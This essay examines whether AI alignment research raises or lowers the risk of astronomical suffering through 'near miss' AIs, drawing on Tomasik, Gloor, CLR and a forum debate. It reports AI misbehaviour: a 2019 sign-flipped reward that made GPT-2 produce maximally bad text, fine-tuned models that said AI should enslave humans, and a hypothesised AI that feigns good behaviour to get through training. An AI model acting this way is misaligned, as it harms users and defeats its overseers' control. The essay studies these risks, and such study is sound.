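# Does AI alignment work reduce or increase the risk of astronomical suffering? The near-miss worry

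## Suffering risks and the choice facing suffering-focused researchers

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers, or people in general, want it to pursue. Many people who do or fund this work fear that an AI far more capable than humans and with goals of its own would wipe out humanity. A smaller group cares most about preventing suffering, and some of its members are unsure whether alignment research helps. They worry that the research could lead to a near miss, an almost-aligned AI that might cause more suffering than one that ignores human values altogether. Others who also prioritize preventing suffering think that, on balance, alignment research still lowers expected suffering.

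Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome, since an AI that faithfully serves a sadist is aligned with the sadist. Aligning AI with ordinary people's values does not guarantee one either. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) warn that aligning powerful systems with society's present values could lock in its moral blind spots.

### Near misses and wide misses

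The standard example of complete failure is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips in the universe as possible. It has no ill will toward people, but almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to gather matter and energy, and people are in the way. Such an AI is a wide miss because its goals have nothing to do with human values. Nobody expects paperclips in particular, but the example gives a fixed point against which to compare other failures.

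A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but are wrong in some way that matters. Suppose people ask an AI to fill the galaxies with happy minds, and its idea of a happy mind is slightly off. It might create enormous numbers of minds that suffer, which a paperclip maximizer would have no particular reason to do. A paperclip maximizer might still cause suffering as a by-product, for instance by running sentient software to plan its factories, so both outcomes are bad and the amount of suffering in each is uncertain.

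A near miss here is an attempt at alignment that falls just short of its target and causes harm because it came so close. This is close to the opposite of the term's meaning in accident reporting, where a near miss is an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have.

### What counts as a suffering risk

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are "risks of events that bring about suffering in ...", according to the standard definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). "Significant" means large relative to the suffering one should otherwise expect in the future, counting only suffering that people can influence.

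The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, adopted that relative standard only after using an absolute one. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) still defined s-risks by the absolute standard, as severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Lukas Gloor, who worked at CLR when it changed the definition, has given two reasons for the change. First, an event could meet the old definition yet be too minor, compared with everything else that might go wrong, to be a priority even for people who care only about suffering. Using the label for such cases made s-risks in general look unimportant. Second, a utopia spread across the galaxy, in which people still had occasional headaches, would contain an astronomical number of headaches. Calling that future an s-risk seemed to imply that somebody ought to prevent the utopia altogether,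 which CLR never meant and which readers told the group they found off-putting.

The change matters for the near-miss debate because the new definition depends on probability as well as size. Even an extremely horrible scenario does not qualify if it is so improbable that it adds little to expected suffering. CLR, for example, classes as an s-risk an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. This event clearly meets the old definition, but whether it meets the new one depends on how much suffering the other possible futures hold, which the example does not specify.

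The same example does show how s-risks differ from the more familiar existential risks. An existential risk threatens to end intelligent life that began on Earth, or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A future with 10³⁵ happy inhabitants has lost little of its potential, however badly another 10²⁵ are suffering. Human extinction, in turn, need not involve any lasting suffering.

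The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* offers factory farming as a precedent for s-risks, which readers new to the subject may find far-fetched. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer, but technology made a cheap method available on a huge scale, and the people using it cared too little about the animals to stop. The analogy shows that progress can multiply suffering without malice, but it doesn't help estimate the probability of any particular AI scenario. CLR accepts that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction.

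### The moral views that make this a hard question

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. In the milder versions in CLR's guide, a much greater amount of good can make up for some added suffering. In the strictest, such as some forms of negative utilitarianism, no amount of good can make up for the worst kinds of suffering. A person can also reach similar priorities by holding that it is bad to create a miserable life and at best neutral to create a happy one.

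In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor prefers a wider term. He calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it implies that its holders should mostly work on making bad outcomes less likely rather than very good ones more likely. The bad outcomes may include inequality or thwarted preferences as well as suffering. Whether a view qualifies depends partly on forecasts, so two people with identical values can be classified differently if one thinks utopia is within reach and the other thinks it is nearly hopeless. As a rough threshold, Gloor suggests that a view is downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, the classification depends on the details.

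Gloor uses an example with invented odds to show why people with such views concentrate on the worst cases. In a tenth of possible futures, the present continues indefinitely on one planet. In another tenth, astronomical suffering spreads through space. One project would turn every future of the first kind into a paradise. Another would cut the chance of the second kind by one percentage point, replacing it with more of the present. The second project prevents more suffering if the astronomical future contains more than eleven times as much suffering as the Earth-bound one. The real multiple would be far larger, because the suffering could spread across whole galaxies.

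The risk of a near miss gives someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally little reason to doubt alignment research, because full alignment would be a vast gain by that person's values. Suppose, for illustration, that a research project raises the chance of full alignment by one percentage point, taken from the chance of a wide miss, and also turns some other wide misses into near misses. Suppose too that the aligned future would contain as much happiness as a near miss would contain suffering, with no suffering of its own, and that a wide miss would contain neither. Someone who weighs the two equally should then welcome the project unless it adds more than one percentage point of near-miss risk. Someone who counts suffering a hundred times as heavily should object if it adds more than a hundredth of a point.

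The second person's answer is also very sensitive to the assumption that a wide miss is empty, which is a guess about what goes on inside a paperclip maximizer's computers. If a wide miss holds even a tenth as much suffering as a near miss, then every success averts that suffering too, and the limit rises from 0.01 to about 0.12 of a point. For the equal weigher, the same change raises the limit only from 1 point to about 1.2.

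Gloor draws the same distinction without the arithmetic. Shifting probability toward futures that are nearly or fully aligned is "most likely net positive" for people who care about reaching utopia as much as about avoiding the worst outcomes, but less clearly worth the risk for people who are downside-focused. Those who weigh the two equally would also have to worry if near misses were far more likely than successes, or if the worst near misses were much worse than utopia is good. But they would need a much more pessimistic forecast than downside-focused people before they had reason to worry.

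### Tomasik's changing judgement of MIRI

The question has changed some decisions, though not very large ones. Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who co-founded CLR and has written more than most on the near miss, has repeatedly changed his mind about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment. He discovered it in 2006, when it was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He thought it neglected animals and paid too little attention to suffering, but that its work was plausibly beneficial on balance. In 2009 he gave it money earmarked for a research topic closer to suffering than what it would otherwise have pursued.

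He stopped in 2010 and 2011 because he had come to fear that the institute's efforts to prevent human extinction might do net harm. He could not tell whether a paperclip maximizer would be better or worse than the "friendly" AI the institute hoped for, from the standpoint of someone trying to reduce suffering. He went back to supporting Vegan Outreach, a charity that encourages people to give up animal products. In those years he donated $12,000 a year, the most his employer, Microsoft, would match.

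By 2014 Tomasik rated MIRI's net impact "very positive with high variance" and endorsed donations to it. Yet he still listed as unclear whether friendly AI would be better or worse than paperclips. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he likewise left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering. So he had reversed his verdict without answering the question that had made him stop. The prospect of compromise persuaded him, because work on friendly AI might benefit people with many different values, including suffering reducers. He still planned to put most of his own resources into his research on how to reduce suffering.

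Tomasik's recommendations have since moved to narrower groups. In a note dated 27 June 2022, which Grilo (2024) reposted in *Brian Tomasik on charity*, he ranks the Center for Reducing Suffering first for reducing expected suffering over the long run, with CLR close behind. He advises both organisations and thinks the first needs funding more. He lists the same two under future suffering on the front page of his website. MIRI appears in neither place, but this is only weak evidence that he thinks alignment research does harm, since the note does not say so and a donor can prefer a small specialist group for many reasons.

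### The decision

A reader who shares these moral views, or gives them some weight, can do alignment research, fund it, do or fund something narrower, or stay out. The case for the first two options depends most on whether alignment work reduces or increases s-risks. CLR's guide concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, a weaker claim than that it makes them worse. A person can reasonably back alignment work without being sure which effect it will have if the expected benefit is large enough, as Tomasik did in 2014. A funder can also attach conditions, as he did in 2009, and a researcher can choose one alignment project over another.

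Researchers have had the narrower option for a decade. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), a paper from the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk, or CLR), proposed a "fail-safe" approach of identifying the futures one least wants and steering AI development away from them, because avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its current work of this kind, which includes experiments on how language models come to adopt malicious personas and proposals for keeping bargaining between AI systems from ending in catastrophic conflict. CLR staff also study whether their own interventions could backfire, so researchers who choose the narrower work still can't be sure that it reduces the risk of suffering.

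Suffering-focused research remains a small field. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was looking for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. According to its *Transparency* page, it began in 2013 with volunteers and spent $28,422 in 2014.

Staying out is roughly what Tomasik does with his personal wealth, which he plans to give over time to animal welfare charities. He wants some of his resources to reduce suffering in the short run, so that he doesn't feel he is "possibly wasting my life on excessive speculation". Staying out is different from opposing alignment research, and CLR urges people who worry about s-risks to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive and flourish. But if alignment research does lower expected suffering, everyone who leaves it for fear of the near miss gives up part of that reduction.

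## The argument that partial alignment could be worse than failure

Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a nearly aligned AI has a reason to create minds, because much of what people value consists of the lives of feeling beings. If its goals are wrong in some detail, its mistakes affect those beings. A precise description of what people want is also a good guide to what they dread most, which becomes dangerous if the AI starts pursuing that instead. Tomasik has analyzed both dangers in more detail than anyone else.

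### A flipped sign and a flawed recipe for happiness

Tomasik calls his first example SignFlip. Programmers give an AI a perfect representation of human values, a function V that assigns higher numbers to better futures, and tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray then hits the hardware and turns V into −V. The AI now works toward the future that people would rank last, spreading through every galaxy it can reach. Tomasik takes the cosmic ray scenario from Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment whose contributors want AI designs to require many errors before such an outcome could occur. He regards SignFlip as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and sanity checks or independent teams could catch a programmer's misplaced minus sign.

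In his second example, MisconfiguredMinds, an AI tries to fill the galaxies with happy minds but builds slightly abnormal brains, and the resulting minds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects the suffering to be far less dense here than in SignFlip, where the AI searches for the arrangement of matter that contains the most suffering and spends all its resources on it. In MisconfiguredMinds, suffering is a side effect of a faulty design, so many of the minds may be well for much of the time, and the AI isn't pushing any of them toward the worst possible state.

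In both cases, spreading one's values can backfire. If campaigners persuade society to care about insects and the sign then flips, the AI has a reason to torment insects too. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for animals might lead the AI to simulate cows as well as people. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count the same computing power could simulate about 28 cows or one human. Anyone who gives a cow more than a twenty-eighth of a human's moral weight should then expect a failure with simulated cows to be worse than one with only simulated humans.

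Tomasik also asks which moral theory would be safest to give an AI, and the answer depends on which error occurs. A goal of creating happiness, with no mention of suffering, is safest if the sign gets flipped, because it contains no concern for suffering that could be inverted. If the error is misconfigured minds, the safest goal is preventing suffering alone, because the AI would not try to fill the universe with happy minds.

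### How near-miss risk changes with more research

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the result would be something like a paperclip maximizer, and near-miss risk would be about zero because nobody had aimed at human values. Perfect research would also bring the risk to zero. The risk peaks somewhere between these extremes, so a little more research raises it before the peak and lowers it after.

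This is the most defensible version of the worry because it requires only that the world has not yet reached the peak, not that alignment research is harmful in general. Nobody has shown where the peak is. But the safe position at the far left of the curve is no longer available, because most commercial language models now go through some safety training. Developers are already aiming at something like human values, and a donor who withdraws from alignment research doesn't stop them. As Tomasik points out, the curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, so near-miss risk could rise while total expected suffering fell.

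### The one-in-a-million calculation

Even a very unlikely sign flip might matter. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could physically exist. An AI built to care about suffering could at best remove all of that, but a sign flip would raise suffering to the maximum. If the probability of a flip is p, expected suffering with such an AI is p times the maximum, even if the AI works perfectly whenever the sign is right. Without the concern for suffering, expected suffering is a millionth of the maximum. So the concern does net harm whenever p is greater than one in a million.

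The result is so lopsided because suffering is rare compared with how much there could be, and people who want less of something rare have far more to lose than to gain. Someone who wants more paperclips, which are also rare, has little to fear from a flip, because a universe with no paperclips is barely worse than the one we expect.

The calculation assumes that a flip reaches the maximum. For that to happen, the AI's picture of human values would have to be complete and accurate, the error would have to leave everything else intact, and the AI would need the power to remake the reachable universe. If those conditions fail only in part, the threshold moves. For small probabilities it is roughly:

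threshold for p ≈ (default suffering × share of it that the concern prevents) ÷ suffering after a flip

Both amounts of suffering are fractions of the possible maximum. If a flip produces only a thousandth of the maximum, the threshold rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If it produces only a millionth, the flipped future is no worse than the default, and the argument fails. Tomasik's figure also assumes that caring about suffering prevents all of the default suffering. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold drops to about one in ten million. No one has good estimates of any of these quantities.

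A second assumption is that the work does not make a flip less likely. Developers are likely to give AI systems human values, which already include some aversion to suffering, whether or not suffering-focused researchers help them. A flip is therefore possible even without their help, and researchers can affect its probability. By Tomasik's numbers, lowering that probability by one in a million would prevent about as much expected suffering as removing all suffering from the default future. The calculation is therefore a reason to be careful about writing concern for suffering into an AI's goals, and Tomasik is unsure whether doing so is a good idea. It is a much weaker reason to avoid alignment research, some of which could prevent a flip.

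### More ordinary routes to a bad outcome

A sign flip requires a precise and unlucky error. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) describes several less exotic ways alignment work could end badly.

The creators of an aligned AI may be cruel or incompetent. They might follow an ideology that hates some group of outsiders, or give every person, including sadists, an astronomical share of resources to use as they like. Gloor counts such cases only loosely as near misses, since the AI does what its makers intended. Leighton and Veldran list a more familiar version, in which governments use AI for pervasive surveillance, repression and punishment.

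In an online discussion in February 2026, one participant argued that near misses typically lead to outcomes worse than extinction, and that one such outcome was becoming more likely by the day, in which the powerful align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that servitude would serve no economic purpose once machines do every job better than people, so much depends on whether the powerful are sadistic or merely selfish. The first participant thought the powerful would still want to feel dominant, even with no economic reason to keep servants. History gives that fear some support, but even the servitude of everyone alive would be small on a cosmic scale unless the rulers also created vast numbers of new subjects.

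Developers might also lock a definition of suffering into an AI before anyone has worked out which beings can suffer. Gloor's example is a digital mind like an insect's. A paperclip maximizer would be just as indifferent to such minds, but an AI with human tastes is more likely to create them, perhaps as wildlife in a simulated landscape that people find beautiful or as characters in virtual-reality games.

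Leighton and Veldran's warning about locked-in blind spots applies most to an AI outside human control. Such an AI might scale up factory farming, spread wild animals and their suffering, or optimize a measure of success that excludes suffering. Better alignment techniques alone would not prevent any of this.

A botched utopia is the route closest to MisconfiguredMinds. Gloor thinks that most failures to specify human values would cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals. But a failed attempt at paradise may be more likely to end in dystopia than a failed attempt at something neutral, because the AI is trying to create as many minds as possible. Gloor left this for further research.

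Threats could cause suffering even if the aligned AI has no flaws. Suppose one AI cares about people and a rival wants its resources. The rival can threaten to create and torture vast numbers of minds unless the first AI gives in. The threat would not work on a paperclip maximizer, which has no objection to torture. The suffering happens if the caring AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat. An AI with a reputation for never giving in would give rivals little reason to threaten it, but a rival could misjudge it or could have committed in advance to carrying out its threats.

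According to Gloor, the vast majority of flawed attempts at alignment would probably lead to no more suffering than the typical unaligned outcome. The case against partial alignment therefore depends on a small share of failures being bad enough to raise the average suffering above that level.

### A sign error at OpenAI

Small inversions sometimes cause the opposite of what people intend. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake Google security warning. Charles Delavan, a campaign worker, told an aide that the email was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password immediately. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake helped attackers get into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

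The closest known case in AI comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then learned to write text that the reward model scored highly. On its own, that method tends to produce nonsense that happens to score well, so the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's language:

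R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives a piece of text, ρ is the probability the original model gives the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug introduced while rewriting their code flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

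If their description meant simply reversing both terms, the result would be −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for moving away from natural language and should have produced gibberish. The model's behaviour fits −r − β log(π/ρ), with the score inverted and the penalty working normally. The description makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, so that one flip reversed both terms and the extra flip of the penalty restored it. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, by the online video maker Writer, reconstructs the error the same way and suggests that deleting a single minus sign could have caused it. Writer calls this plausible rather than certain, since OpenAI never released the exact details.

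A sign error is usually harmless and easy to spot because it ruins the output. Here the working penalty kept the model fluent while the labelers' disapproval trained it to produce more of what they had rejected. This is SignFlip on a very small scale. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler stop a training run that was going wrong, a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord.

The episode is weaker evidence for the assumption that a flip reaches the worst possible outcome. The model reached the bottom of a crude rating scale for short texts, and explicit writing is far from the worst thing people can imagine. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. A more powerful search for low scores might have left that range and produced text that was merely strange.

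### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have since found that a language model can become broadly misaligned without any sign error. In an experiment first reported in February 2025, a team that included a researcher at CLR fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice to people who had asked harmless questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate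 of misaligned answers was about 50%.

The team named the effect emergent misalignment and ran controls to find its cause. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. It also did not appear when the examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

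This effect supports the near-miss worry less than it first appears to, because it does not depend on alignment training. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which was trained only to predict text and never taught to be helpful or harmless. They cite other work in which models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it. A model that has learned what people consider good has also learned what they consider evil, and a small push might move it from one to the other. But this potential for hostility seems to be present before anyone tries to align the model, so skipping alignment training would not remove it.

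What happens inside the model remains disputed. This matters because a model that had taken on a villain's character, with a villain's steady aims, would be closer to an optimizer than one that only gives scattered bad answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of such characters. They searched four open models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable themes. Artificially strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning produced at most 35% in any of the models. The web documents that most strongly activated such features were often stories of villains and domination.

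Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil character. They measured how close each test question lay to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. After training, answers tended to be more evil the closer the question was to those examples, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

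The hostile models do not describe themselves consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which they resembled. A model trained on insecure code chose the aligned one every time, although it had given at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65% of the test questions. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice almost always chose the misaligned one.

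Susceptibility also varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the increase in bad behaviour from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The most susceptible model averaged 0.565, while the two newest averaged 0.079 and 0.001. The model that averaged 0.079 still became noticeably more deceptive, and the 0.001 score may reflect how the fine-tuning method interacts with that model's unusual architecture.

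None of these models is close to an AI that optimizes for suffering. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and a model that gives a hostile answer to one question in five is not pursuing hostility in the other four. To produce anything like SignFlip, an AI would have to keep the same aim across situations, choose its actions by how much suffering they cause, and have the power to create or control minds. The GPT-2 bug did involve an inverted objective, but it affected only short pieces of text. Emergent misalignment affects a much wider range of topics but shows no sign of a single objective. Most of the features that Vetter and colleagues could use to make a model hostile related to power and control, which is closer to Gloor's cruel rulers than to an AI that pursues suffering for its own sake.

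## The argument that alignment work lowers suffering on balance

An AI with no interest in minds can still create them, because they may be the most efficient way to do its work. This possibility weakens the case against partial alignment, which assumes that a paperclip maximizer, unlike a near miss, would leave the universe almost free of suffering because it has no interest in minds.

### Suffering in a wide miss

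Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to steer an animal's behaviour, since evolution arrived at it. An AI that builds worker robots or bodiless software agents might make them capable of pain if that made them work better. These workers might feel little pleasure. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson theorises that negative emotions trigger specific responses such as flight, while positive ones encourage play, through which individuals build up skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would have little use for workers who build up these resources for themselves, so it could end up with a population that feels fear and distress but hardly any joy.

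The same AI might simulate humans in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to learn how people behave, and delete them afterwards. It could also simulate evolution, including all the animals that starve or get eaten, to estimate how often intelligent life arises elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime".

An indifferent AI would accept all this suffering for "even the slightest benefit to its objectives", according to *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. A compassionate AI would still need workers and research, but it would give up some efficiency to reduce the suffering involved. It might run fewer or coarser simulations, or choose a robot design that was slightly slower but happy most of the time. If it had no rivals, it could also stop suffering it did not cause, such as cruelty for entertainment.

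On this view, extinction from a cause other than AI, such as a pandemic, would probably end any prospect of life from Earth spreading through space, along with whatever suffering that would bring. But an AI that killed everyone would probably spread through space itself.

Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but Gloor argues that there could be so many digital minds that even a 5% credence in digital suffering makes a big difference. If many simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI is likely to create them in large numbers, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, it may create few minds that suffer.

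Tomasik gives another reason to expect few suffering minds from a paperclip-making AI. Setting up factories on different planets takes flexible intelligence, but running them might not. Simple machines could repeat the same steps with few accidents and no hunger or predators. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, because people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks and such a machine would meet very few. He still expects the AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and planning. An AI pursuing human values may need far more computation, because a happy simulated life takes computing power for as long as it lasts, while a finished paperclip needs none.

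In the same 2014 essay, Tomasik assigned made-up numbers to the suffering in two futures, one under a rogue AI and one under an AI inspired by human values. The units are arbitrary, and a negative number means suffering prevented.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and other subprocesses | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | 10 | – |
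| Unforeseen ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lived | 100 | 70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | 3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228.2** |

Tomasik doesn't add up the figures, and he warns of "huge error bars". The gap between the totals is smaller than most of the individual guesses. A rogue AI that wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, would prefer a smaller universe, and Tomasik suggests that the 100 units from expansion might then become 50 units prevented, which would cut the rogue total to 60. The figures therefore don't establish which future would contain more suffering. They do show that someone who takes both futures seriously can find a lot of suffering to count in the rogue column. The human column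 leaves out near misses, which Tomasik discusses separately.

Tomasik also gives two reservations about his near-miss argument on his website, Reducing Suffering. First, the AI in MisconfiguredMinds may have absorbed enough of human values to avoid creating people or animals in the very worst agony, even as it fills galaxies with anxious and depressed minds, whereas a paperclip maximizer has no such inhibition. Second, many near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience so badly that they create far fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned AI would, and so perhaps less suffering, especially if the aligned AI inherits some of humanity's nastier impulses. Tomasik still thinks that outcomes like SignFlip could be bad enough to outweigh both points even at a low probability, but he says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion.

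### What developers will do anyway

Even if near misses are worse than wide misses, alignment research raises the risk of astronomical suffering only if it makes near misses more common. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael St. Jules reasoned that safety work could make s-risks worse by making human extinction less likely, because some of the futures in which AI kills everyone would contain little suffering.

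One respondent warned that people with careers in AI safety are probably biased toward believing their work does good. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed defence and noted his own conflict of interest.

Byrnes compares building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye, an AI that tries to do what people want, scores very well. Some other parts of the board carry huge penalties, because an AI with roughly human concerns could cause astronomical suffering. Missing the board, which represents building a paperclip maximizer, scores zero. Improving developers' aim could do harm if they would otherwise miss the board, but Byrnes thinks they will hit it regardless, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they want, whether or not they worry about the distant future, and the obvious techniques are good enough to reach the board but not the bullseye. Alignment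 research would then mostly turn near misses into bullseyes.

Byrnes was right about the motive, since companies already train their models to behave as people want. It is less certain that this would give a far more capable AI goals anywhere near human ones. Byrnes limits his claim to the type of AI architecture that he works on and considers most likely. Researchers with other architectures in mind worry about an AI that picks up a goal of its own during training and behaves well only to get through it. Such an AI might want something as arbitrary as an all-white field of view, even after its developers had made a reasonable effort to prevent that. This worry arose over trained neural networks, which the leading companies build, so his claim may not apply to most of the systems that matter.

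### How narrow the worst outcomes are

To build a utopia, developers would have to give an AI an enormous amount of information about what people value, and they would need nearly the same information with the sign reversed to build a hell. One participant in an online discussion concluded that an accidental suffering maximizer is possible only within a very thin band of technical ability. On this view, developers whose tools are too crude for a utopia can't build a hell either, and instead get an AI with more or less random goals that quickly kills everyone. Once their tools are good enough for a hell, they can almost certainly build the utopia instead.

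The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a milder version of this point in its guide, arguing that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures are unlikely to produce an AI that aims to increase it. The range of near misses that could do so may be wider than it sounds, though. In 2019, OpenAI accidentally inverted a rating scale while using tools far too crude to build a utopia.

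The information argument is also hard to reconcile with Byrnes's. He expects ordinary techniques to bring an AI's goals close to the intended ones, whereas the information argument depends on those techniques leaving its goals close to random. The participant who made the information argument conceded that anyone who expects rough alignment to work well enough to prevent extinction should take the risk of hell more seriously. Both arguments can hold only if near misses are easy to reach but only a tiny fraction of them are terrible.

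*Why are we so complacent about AI hell* makes a similar comparison with a shooting range, where missing the people beside you is much easier than hitting the centre of the target. The post treats this as a reason to think that s-risks are easier to prevent than misalignment. It calls for newcomers from outside both fields to work on s-risks, while alignment researchers stay where they are. It puts the chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after superintelligence arrives at 0.1% to 10%, mainly because several AIs might come into conflict. A single uncooperative system with perhaps 1% of the others' power could be enough to start a war. A war can cause terrible suffering that nobody specified, so the narrowness of the target offers little reassurance about this risk.

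### St. Jules's objections

St. Jules wasn't convinced that better alignment reduces suffering, even among AIs that are already partly aligned. He saw a continuous scale from random goals to full alignment, with no obvious point where safety work switches from raising the risk of suffering to lowering it. If an AI becomes more dangerous as it moves away from random goals because it takes more interest in sentient beings, the danger might keep growing all the way to full alignment. A better-aligned AI might create more sentient beings and face a greater risk of conflict with others.

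The objection is a fair reply to anyone who assumes without argument that the danger peaks at an intermediate level of alignment, but it doesn't show that the danger keeps rising as alignment improves. A better-aligned AI may create more minds, but it should also get better at looking after them. Byrnes relies on the second effect when he says that basically no human wants astronomical suffering. Neither he nor the person who raised the objection had a way to measure which effect is larger.

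Byrnes suspected that he and St. Jules were thinking of different fields. St. Jules seemed to mean an attempt to give an AI the full range of human values. Byrnes agreed that this adds the risks of sign flips and threats from other AIs. But he counts as safety research any work that reduces the risk of catastrophic accidents with advanced AI, including work on whether anyone should attempt such ambitious alignment at all, and researchers might end up recommending against it. St. Jules answered that the two are hard to separate in practice. He argued that a paper on how machines can learn human values could later help somebody build the risky kind of AI, even if the researchers who wrote it would advise against that. He also doubted that researchers would reach a justified consensus when it mattered most.

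More generally, St. Jules described himself as clueless about such work in the philosophical sense, meaning that he saw serious reasons to expect both good and bad effects and had no principled way to weigh them. A small extra benefit on one side would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is much larger. He was looking for combinations of projects whose risks might offset one another.

Byrnes found this too pessimistic. He imagined two equally skilled teams that each have an hour with the rulebook of a new board game. One team studies it, while the other throws it away and watches television. The first team's plans may turn out to be bad, but Byrnes would still bet on that team. He argued that it is likewise clearly better for a researcher to spend time on what happens after a sign error than for nobody to think about it.

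The comparison works well for that example but less well for alignment in general. Studying the rules of a game rarely makes a team play worse, but the near-miss worry is that a partly successful attempt at alignment could be worse than none. St. Jules also raised a concern about publication. Researchers differ in their values and in the trade-offs they would make, so a published finding may help people whose projects its author would consider harmful.

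By the end, both accepted that some publications do good on some plausible views and no harm on any, while others do good on some views and harm on others. Byrnes put most technical safety research in the first group. He thought St. Jules put almost all of it in the second, and St. Jules agreed that this was the crux. St. Jules also remarked that they had hardly discussed specific projects. They could have tested their disagreement about proportions on a list of actual papers.

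### A small model of the disagreement

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows which quantities the two sides dispute. Suppose some piece of work moves probability d from a wide miss to a near miss, and probability e from a near miss to full alignment. Let W, N and A stand for the suffering in a wide miss, a near miss and full alignment. Expected suffering then changes by:

d(N − W) − e(N − A)

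In an invented example, suffering is 1 after a success (A), 10 after a wide miss (W) and 100 after a near miss (N). Alignment work moves a probability e = 0.01 from near misses to successes, which lowers expected suffering by 0.01 × 99, or 0.99. It also moves a probability d from wide misses to near misses. If d = 0.02, this adds 0.02 × 90, or 1.8, so the work raises expected suffering by 0.81. If d = 0.005, it adds only 0.45, and expected suffering falls by 0.54. The two effects cancel when d is 0.011, slightly more than e. So when near misses are far worse than the other outcomes, alignment work lowers suffering only if it removes at least roughly as many near misses as it creates.

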